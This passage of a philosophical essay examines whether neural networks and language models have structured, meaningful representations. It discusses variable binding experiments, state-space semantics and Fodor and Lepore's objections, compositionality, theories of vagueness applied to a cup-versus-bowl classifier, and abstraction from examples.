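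The division between networks and general procedures is not absolute. Shea mentions that some components of language models perform fairly general operations, such as attending to whatever word is the object of a sentence. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, argues that dependence on content comes in degrees in modern networks. People are not perfectly general reasoners either. Like language models, they solve reasoning problems more accurately when the subject is familiar and the conclusion plausible.

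### Networks that keep track of who has what

Fodor and Pylyshyn's work on systematicity led to a dilemma for anyone who proposes neural networks as models of thought. If a network has no representations with recombinable parts, it cannot explain why people who can think one thing can also think its rearrangements. If it has them, it is only a symbol-manipulating machine built in a different way. Millière describes two usual replies, that human thought is less systematic than the argument assumes, and that networks can have structured representations without working like a conventional computer program.

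Evidence for structured representations comes mainly from variable binding, the ability to attach a value to a name and look it up later. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs made of lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j". The last line names a letter, and the network has to give its value. To answer 2 for "w", it has to follow the chain from w to j to k and ignore lines that lead elsewhere. The chains have up to four steps.

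For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. Then it learned to favour numbers from the first two lines, which was often correct because of how the researchers generated the programs, and its accuracy rose to 56%. Its accuracy later jumped again, and the finished network gave the right answer for more than 99.9% of new programs.

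To find out how, Wu and colleagues used activation patching, replacing activations with those from a run in which the chain started with a different number. If a replaced activation carried the number, the answer changed to the new one. When the number was on the first line, the network usually sent it straight to the end, as the earlier shortcut would. In other programs, the number moved along the chain, at least to some extent, as it passed through the layers, though in chains of four steps the researchers could not trace it past the second assignment. They conclude that the general method developed on top of the shortcuts and overrides them only when necessary.

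The network thus passes the second and third tests within its small domain, where any letter can have any digit as its value. It had to pass them because no shortcut solves all the programs. Naming the animal in a photograph does not require a network to pass these tests, so this result shows that networks can learn to do so, but not that image or Go networks have.

Language models trained on ordinary text also bind properties to things. Their written answers pass all four tests easily, but so does any English text, and Chalmers points out that the reasoning a model writes out often misdescribes how it reached its answer. The evidence from activations is therefore more important. When a model reads that the cup is blue and the bowl is green, it has to keep "blue" with the cup. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) summarizes earlier work which found that models mark each thing and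 its property with matching vectors, and that changing a few directions that record the order of mention can attach the property to the wrong thing. Chalmers describes a related method that detects names and countries in the activations, then checks which are bound together, to recover propositions like "Greg lives in Italy". The researchers supply the relation "lives in", so the method recovers only the kinds of statement they look for.

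*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) extended this to several relations at once. In one example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, so Berlin belongs to the second person and the second relation. In a middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter language model, the activations for such words formed a rough grid, with the number of the person along one direction and the number of the relation along another.

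The researchers then moved the activation for "Berlin" to other places in the grid and asked the model where Jose lives, using Sean and Perm as an example of the relation. The logit for "Berlin" was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly with distance from the centre. Shifting the relation number in the question lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the answer for the next relation. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced the number of correct answers, but disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

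This representation varies by degrees and still encodes which person stands in which relation to which city, so graded activations are no evidence against sentence-like structure. But the grid's directions represent only order of mention, such as "second person" and "second relation", so the names and the meaning of "lives in" must come from elsewhere in the model. The texts also contain only positive statements, so the experiment does not test whether the model could represent a negative one, such as "Jose does not live in Berlin", in the same way.

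Visualizations of bound variables are weaker evidence. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) shows that a model's activations for the same variable form a tight cluster across random programs, far from the clusters for other variables. But the researchers had first trained a probe to identify the variable and kept only the 30 dimensions it relied on most. Selecting dimensions this way tends to produce separate clusters by itself.

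This kind of binding makes the first half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma hard to defend for language models. Millière resists the second half by calling the binding "fuzzy". A memory slot in a conventional program works the same way whatever it holds, but the directions that hold names and values in a network are not always independent. In Wu and colleagues' network, for example, the surviving shortcuts show that its method can depend on where a value appears. Millière argues that if every system with recombinable parts counted as a symbol machine, the claim that thought requires one would become trivial.

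### What nobody has put into words yet

A network could have any of these structures before anyone can describe the structure. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* proposes an account of understanding that does not depend on words. On this account, a system understands a property of its subject if it has an adequate internal model that tracks the property without memorising cases, stable links connect the model to the subject, and the system can use the model to work out the property. Othello-GPT qualifies because its internal representation of the board follows the game and affects which moves it predicts.

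The account also separates symbolic understanding, which the system can express in explicit terms, from tacit understanding, which it cannot. A physicist catching a ball has some tacit understanding of its path but does not solve Newton's equations to catch it. Strong chess players likewise recognise patterns that they cannot fully describe. This supports the idea that networks can grasp something without stating it, but it leaves open how what they grasp is structured, since a map and a set of statements would meet the account's criteria equally well.

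A representation can easily seem to lack structure when researchers have not yet found the right way to describe it. Othello-GPT's representation of the board, for example, seemed to have no simple form until researchers probed for "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white".

The same account recounts how a small transformer learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 and 5 make 2. It was trained on 60% of the possible pairs and soon answered those almost perfectly, but it failed on the rest for a long time before its accuracy on them also rose sharply. An analysis showed that its scores had come to depend mainly on the sum of the two numbers. In a similar network, researchers had traced the method to rotations, like turning a wheel with 113 positions from 0 by 110 steps and then by 5, so that it stops at 2.

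We can now describe in a sentence what such a network does, but that does not make the rotations sentence-like, just as describing a map does not turn it into a text. A representation that we cannot describe may still be propositional. Chalmers allows for propositions that no existing language can express, and suggests that researchers may need new notation to record them. The difficulty of defining thickness is therefore no evidence about the form in which a Go network represents it, if it does.

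An experiment like the one with the cup and the bowl would provide such evidence. A researcher could take positions with two white groups, one thick and one weak, find the activations that seem to encode the difference, and swap them. If the network then defended the thick group and left the weak one alone, it would have one representation of thickness that it can attach to either group. If the swap only disrupted its play, its representation of thickness might be inseparable from the particular stones, as an expression is hard to separate from a face.

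## What the findings support in a theory of meaning

People apply words like "thick" and "cup" by degrees and without a definition. Trained networks sort Go positions and photographs with activation vectors that also vary by degrees. This similarity suggests, but does not establish, that the meaning of such a word is a vector or a region of an activation space, and that its vagueness is just the gradual change from one part of the space to another.

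If a network names cups reliably and nobody gave it a definition, then learning to name cups does not require one. One such network is enough to prove this, even if it is unlike a person in every other way. But a theory of what "cup" means has more to do, and a network can be excellent at naming cups without doing any of the four tasks that Fodor and Lepore (1999) give such a theory in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. The theory should state the conditions under which sentences are true, explain how the meaning of a phrase depends on its words, identify what a good translation preserves, and supply the contents of the beliefs and desires that explain what people do.

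### Whether two networks can mean the same

In the late 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in the activation space of a brain or network, and that two concepts are similar in meaning if they lie close together. Critics named this view state-space semantics. It resembles Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, except that the dimensions are neurons or units instead of qualities such as hue.

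In a 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore objected that positions can be compared for closeness only within one space. No two brains have the same neurons, so a position in one brain has no counterpart in another until someone decides which dimensions correspond. Deciding whether two dimensions stand for the same thing raises the original problem of what makes two meanings the same.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that one can compare the distances between points instead of matching the dimensions. Suppose a network with two units places red at (0, 0), yellow at (3, 0) and blue at (0, 4). The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. A network with three units places the same colours at (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 9), where the distances are 6, 8 and 10. Each distance is twice the corresponding one in the first network, so the two lists have a correlation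 of 1.

They tested this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In one experiment the networks had three to ten hidden units, the units between input and output. Some networks received readings of the light at 61 wavelengths. Others received little more than the sample's number in a list sorted by colour.

| Distances compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
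| light readings and the hidden units trained on them | 0.23 |
| networks of different sizes, all trained on light readings | 0.93 |
| networks of different sizes, all trained on list numbers | 0.93 |
| networks trained on light readings and networks trained on list numbers | about 0.3 |

The second and third rows are a good answer to the worry about different numbers of neurons. The networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement as one another without simply copying the arrangement of their inputs. The last row is less encouraging, because these networks sorted the same samples into the same five categories but had different "senses". Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low figure to short training. In an earlier experiment, networks with three different encodings of the light agreed at above 0.8, but those encodings already resembled one another.

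Two networks can also correlate highly and still place one shade very differently, because each of the 627 samples affects only 626 of the 196,251 distances between samples, about 0.3%. Larger differences also occur. Townsend (2023) extended the method to face-recognition networks and found that the relations between categories of faces can vary from one network to another.

Fodor and Lepore think the reply answers the wrong question. Distances between activation vectors show whether two brains are in similar states, but a further argument is needed to show that similar states have similar contents. They imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks rocks are more alive than turtles, and they ask whether the two have the same concept of a rock. A comparison of distances would at least detect the disagreement, since rocks and turtles would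 be closer together for one person than for the other. But it would give only a degree of similarity, and the theory includes no threshold below which the two people are thinking of different things.

This problem also arises in practice, because people know different things about nearly everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the philosopher Calvo Garzón that two people's activation patterns for "grandmother" are bound to differ greatly, because their grandmothers have different names, faces and characters. If everything a person knows about a thing helps determine their concept of it, hardly any two people share a concept. The entry adds that rival theories face the same problem, so it is not specific to vectors.

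Researchers don't agree on how to measure similarity between neural systems. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes many competing methods and no settled answer to what makes two systems alike. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that inferring a shared mechanism from such comparisons could produce contradictory findings about brains and image networks. The odd-one-out studies give this argument some support, because people and a network often made the same choice for different reasons.

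Churchland could accept all of this and say that similarity is enough. Two Go players may have slightly different ideas of thickness and still have a useful discussion about a wall. For many purposes that seems right. But Fodor and Lepore point out that things are always similar in some respect, and that the respect can matter a great deal. A zircon looks much like a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond may refuse a zircon. A theory of meaning based only on how close two contents are cannot explain this refusal.

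### Pet fish and black cats

A guppy is a rather poor example of a pet or a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used such cases in 1981 to argue against the idea that concepts are prototypes. Suppose people rate the guppy 0.4 as a pet, 0.5 as a fish and 0.9 as a pet fish. The usual rule for combining degrees takes the lower of the pet and fish ratings, which gives 0.4 instead of 0.9. Averaging the prototypes fails too, because the midpoint between a typical pet and a typical fish is something like a cross between a dog and a trout, not a guppy.

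A network trained on pictures of pet fish could form a new prototype for them, but language has an unlimited number of phrases. Nobody has a prototype for "pet fish that a dentist returned to the shop", yet anyone who knows the words understands it, so its meaning must come from its parts. According to Fodor and Lepore, this works only if each word contributes exactly the same thing to every phrase, so "brown" has to mean the same in "brown dog" as in "brown cat".

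They argue that similarity cannot replace sameness here because similarity is not transitive. Part of the meaning of "the leopard is on the mat" resembles the meaning of "cat", since both animals are felines. It also resembles part of the meaning of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", since leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But no part of the meaning of the explosion sentence resembles the meaning of "cat". They think translation fails for the same reason. A finite set of rules can translate infinitely many sentences only by translating their parts, and small mismatches between the parts can become large ones in the whole sentence.

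Vectors can meet this demand if the network combines them in the right way. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues argued in 2024 that concepts are probably vectors, partly because vectors can carry structure as well as similarity. An older method, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990, shows how. Let "black" be (1, 0), "white" (0, 1), "cat" (1, 0) and "dog" (0, 1). To bind a colour to an animal, one multiplies each number of the first vector by each number of the second:

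- black cat and white dog: (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- white cat and black dog: (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The two scenes have different vectors, and the cat's colour is easy to recover. The first and third numbers of the sum encode it, and in the first scene they are (1, 0), the original vector for "black".

This method is a good reply to the charge that vectors cannot combine at all. It also supports much of Fodor and Lepore's point, because it works only if the same vector for "black" enters every product. This requirement is not a problem within one network. But the product, not similarity, combines the vectors, and a network that merely places similar things close together need not have such an operation.

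Whether trained networks learn such operations is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2018 experiment by João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake in which small networks carried out commands in a simple artificial language. The networks correctly followed "jump around right", a phrase that never appeared in their training, but did very badly on commands longer or shorter than those they had trained on. The more recent networks that track variables, or who lives where, do better, though researchers have shown this for only a few kinds of structure.

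The guppy remains a problem for prototypes even if vectors can be combined. People know that pet fish live in small tanks and that guppies are cheap and colourful, and a rule that uses only the prototypes of "pet" and "fish" lacks this information. A natural conclusion is that "pet fish" means something that is both a pet and a fish, and that people's idea of a typical one comes from what they know about the world. Graded vectors that match typicality ratings, as some image networks' vectors partly do, could then accurately model people's ideas of what is typical without modelling what the words mean.

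### What makes a vector about cats

Suppose activation along one direction in an image network is high for cats, but also for a rug with cat-like fur. The direction might stand for cats, for a kind of texture, or for pictures that people label "cat". Its position in activation space does not determine which. If the network locates cats by how furry and how large they are, a theory of meaning still has to explain what makes one direction stand for furriness. Placing that direction in a further space raises the same question about the directions in that space.

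On a causal theory, a direction represents whatever causes it to be active. According to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland came to rely on causes to explain what the dimensions mean. They ask why causes should not then fix the meaning of "dog" directly, without a space. The causal theory also has trouble with mistakes. If a rug with cat-like fur activates the same direction as a cat, the direction would seem to represent "cat or cat-like fur", and the network would not be mistaken about the rug.

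A functional account allows for mistakes because it defines the direction's meaning by its function. Training strengthened the direction because it helped the network label pictures of cats as "cat", so its activity for the rug is an error. This works fairly well when training includes cases that separate the candidate meanings, but otherwise the function is as ambiguous as the example pictures behind a concept vector. Go is a better case because the result of a game does not depend on labels, so KataGo's misjudgements of rings still count as errors.

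On a third kind of answer, meaning depends on use. The output labelled "cat" is about cats because English speakers use the word for cats and the programmers adopted it. We can then easily say that the network was wrong about the rug, but the standard for correctness comes from the speakers. Two networks with identical weights would produce the same activation vectors given the same input, even if their outputs were labelled with different words.

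### Whether a language model's words mean anything

If use gives words their meaning, a language model's words might have meaning too, since the model learned them from people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they do not, because words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if their producer has suitable intentions, and language models lack them.

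The argument for the first premise starts with ambiguous words. Suppose a speaker mistakes a cricket bat in a window, which everyone else recognizes, for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would call the statement false, so the speaker's intention must have determined which meaning "bat" had. Vague words also depend on intentions. A babysitter who calls a five-year-old of 130 cm "quite tall" says something true, because the babysitter means tall for a five-year-old. The same sentence would be false if the babysitter meant tall for a person in general.

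Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not require speakers to think any of this in words. The speakers' attitudes can be implicit, which means that they encode information nonconceptually and have no propositional content. An implicit belief about a system consists of internal units that correspond to the things in it and whose properties vary with the properties of those things. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seems to meet this modest requirement, at least for the state of each square. Experiments should therefore be able to test whether a language model has implicit beliefs about what words mean.

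Some of their reasons for the second premise are weak. They say the model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true of the first layer, but later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the vector for "bat" in a text about caves differs from the one in a text about cricket. A thought experiment supports the premise better. If a community's texts looked exactly like English but its words referred to quite different things, a model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so nothing inside it could make its words refer to one set of things and not the other. This applies only to models that learn from text alone. If the community used "cat" for dogs, the training data for a model like CLIP, which learns from captioned photographs, would pair "cat" with photographs of dogs, and the model's weights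 would come out differently.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that nothing inside the model has to fix what its words refer to. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to a teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy's claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even though she has no true beliefs about him. The name refers to Peano because of its history among the people she got it from, and a language model's words have such a history too.

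The reply to this comes from Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. A speaker has to intend to keep the old reference. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention can be so slight that there is no clear argument that a model lacks it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that speakers also need specific intentions to settle which "bat" they mean. It is hard to tell who is right without a better account of what such an intention would be in a network. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, people learn things from chatbots by treating the output as if a competent speaker had produced it.

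The idea that meanings are activation vectors gets no support from the view that a word's history fixes its reference, because the vectors would then not fix it. If meaning instead requires speakers' intentions, the vectors are not enough unless they also amount to intentions.

Conceptual role semantics fits vectors better. On this theory, a word's meaning depends on its role in reasoning. Piantadosi and Felix Hill apply the theory to language models, where the relations between vectors might reproduce that role. It works best for logical words. To mean "and" by a word is to be ready to infer a combined statement from its two parts, and each part from the combined statement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages. A circuit is much less likely to match the roles of thousands of words at once by coincidence, but the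 example of the imaginary community shows that even a complete pattern of text can fit more than one interpretation.

### Fifty vessels from cup to bowl

The gradual change in a network's output looks like a model of vagueness, and it is natural to hope that it favours one theory of vagueness over the others. Imagine a row of 50 vessels. The first is 1.01 times as wide as it is deep, each later one is wider by 0.02, and the last has a ratio of 1.99. A classifier with the labels "cup" and "bowl" gives a vessel with ratio *r* the probability

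*p*(cup) = σ(10 · (1.5 − *r*)),

where σ is the S-shaped function from linear probes.

| Ratio | *p*(cup) | Printed label |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.99 | cup |
| 1.21 | 0.95 | cup |
| 1.41 | 0.71 | cup |
| 1.49 | 0.52 | cup |
| 1.51 | 0.48 | bowl |
| 1.59 | 0.29 | bowl |
| 1.79 | 0.05 | bowl |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | bowl |

This series of vessels is an example of the paradox of the heap. The first vessel is a cup, and no step changes the probability by more than 0.05, so it seems absurd that one step could turn a cup into something else. Yet the last vessel is not a cup, and the printed label changes at the step from 1.49 to 1.51.

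Three theories of vagueness can each take over these numbers:

- Epistemicism holds that "cup" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. The 0.71 at a ratio of 1.41 is then a degree of confidence that the vessel lies on the cup side of it. One particular step does turn a cup into something else, and nobody can know which.
- Supervaluationism holds that there are many acceptable ways to draw the boundary. A vessel is definitely a cup if it counts as one on all of them, and 0.71 is roughly the share of acceptable boundaries that make this vessel a cup. Every acceptable boundary has a step where cups end, but there is no step where they end on all of them.
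- Degree theories hold that the vessel is a cup to degree 0.71. On a common rule, the statement "if this vessel is a cup, so is the next" loses only as much truth as the degree drops between the two. Each of the 49 statements is then at least 0.95 true, but the small losses add up to about 0.985, which is nearly everything.

The label changes suddenly because the classifier must give a single word. A programmer who believed in degrees would write the same rule, so the sudden change does not favour epistemicism. The smooth curve does not favour degrees either, because uncertainty about a sharp boundary produces the same curve. The theories differ on combined statements. At a ratio of 1.49, the degree theorist's usual rule makes "this is a cup and it is not a cup" almost half true, while the other two theories make it plainly false. An ordinary image classifier has no output for such statements.

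Studies of people's ratings leave the choice open in the same way. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, used 16,800 ratings of sentences such as "Tom had his birthday recently", covering four time expressions, six events and various lengths of time. They fitted one curve for each event and one for each expression, and used the output of the event curve as the input to the expression curve. The fitted spread was about 16 hours for brushing one's teeth and more than four years for getting married, so "recently" can apply to a marriage much longer after the event.

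Kenneweg and colleagues give their curves an epistemicist reading, as uncertainty about sharp boundaries. But they took the bell shape for the time expressions from earlier work on closeness to a prototype, an approach they group with degree theories. The ratings would have been the same on either reading. The model is epistemicist because the researchers decided to read it that way, and reading 0.71 as a degree of cuphood is also a decision.

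### Abstraction from examples

Networks may still explain how people acquire concepts, even if they do not explain what words mean. In 1690 John Locke described the general idea of a triangle as neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this, since no triangle could look like that. Berkeley and David Hume proposed that people think of particular triangles and let them stand for the rest, but Hume admitted that nobody could explain how the mind finds suitable examples.

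In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner argues that image networks show how abstraction from experience can work. The layers of such a network transform a picture step by step into forms that are less and less affected by nuisance variation, meaning differences in position, size or angle that do not matter to the category. Much of this tolerance comes from pooling units, which pass on only the highest of several neighbouring activations. If four edge detectors give (0, 0.9, 0, 0) for one picture and (0, 0, 0.9, 0) for another, the pooling unit gives 0.9 for both, so the exact place of the edge no longer matters. After many such steps, very different triangles can produce similar vectors. Locke's general idea of a triangle then makes sense as a region of vector space that contains all kinds of triangle, and nobody has to imagine an impossible figure.

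One of Buckner's examples is Go, whose expert players often explain their moves with abstractions such as "influence" and "connection". Without tree search, AlphaGo's policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, one of the best earlier programs, which simulated 100,000 games for each move. This is strong evidence that a network can learn a great deal of skill from examples, but much weaker evidence that it learned the players' abstractions, because the result of a game cannot show whether the network uses them.

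Buckner's paper deals only with how an individual sorts things into categories. It sets aside concepts in the logician Gottlob Frege's sense, which different people can share and which have objective standards of correctness. So even if the argument succeeds completely, it explains how a person might come to group cups together, but not what makes it correct to call something a cup.

Edmund Husserl argued in 1901 that theories of abstraction cannot explain even how we group things, because everything belongs to many groups of similar things. A red triangle resembles a red square in one way and a green triangle in another. To learn "triangle", one has to attend to the similarity in shape, and anyone who can do that already has the general idea of shape. If the similarity itself consists in a further similarity, the explanation never ends.

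This objection seems too strong for networks. A network can learn to classify pictures by shape without already having a concept of shape or recognising that shape is what makes them alike. Training changes its weights until differences of shape affect the answer and differences of colour do not. But training still needs something to select the right similarity, and most classifiers rely on labels from people who already have the concept.

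A related objection, which is harder to answer, draws on W. V. Quine's view that thinking of a cat as an object involves more than noticing something cat-like. It also involves knowing when one has met the same cat again, and when there are two cats and not one. A classifier could give "cat" the same high score for one large cat and for three small ones. It could also recognise photographs of a particular cat without representing it as one animal that was on the sofa yesterday and is in the garden today, since its training doesn't require that. But the objection concerns what classifiers learn, and networks trained on other tasks can do more. Some, for example, keep track of which variable has which value through a long program, although nobody built them to store symbols.

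### Success with other concepts

A network could also learn by abstraction and arrive at concepts that are not ours. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, asks whether a network that does a human task must have learned the human concepts for it. A network could correctly tell sweaters from shoes by the shapes that define them or by other cues that people use, such as shoelaces. It could also do so by cues that people ignore, such as the fine texture of knitted wool, or by incidental features of the data set, such as the background.

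Engineers often adapt part of a trained network to a new task with few further examples. This works well, so the network must have learned more than the accidents of one data set. But a cue such as woollen texture would also be useful for new tasks. Adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes that mislead a network, suggest that networks do rely on such cues. In a well-known case, a faint pattern that people could not see made a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. The cues behind such mistakes can be reliable in ordinary photographs. A representation can therefore be general and useful and still differ from any human concept. Freiesleben speculates that useful concepts of this kind outnumber human ones.

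Freiesleben's account, much like the theories that Millière and Buckner describe, requires a representation of a concept both to respond to the concept and to affect the tasks that need it. Single units mostly do badly on the second condition. In one study, removing units that seemed to match a concept lowered accuracy on a class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in an extreme case. This is evidence against single units representing concepts on their own, but we would expect it if many units represent a concept together.

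A network might meet both conditions and still lack the human concept. The philosopher Florian Boge suggests that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which function like a concept in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its connections to other concepts. A Go network might, for example, represent how many moves the opponent would need to cut a group apart. This number would be high for most thick groups, and changing the network's representation of it would change how the network plays near them. But players also use the word "thick" to criticise a move, compare two walls and apply a proverb, and the network could win all its games with the proxy alone.
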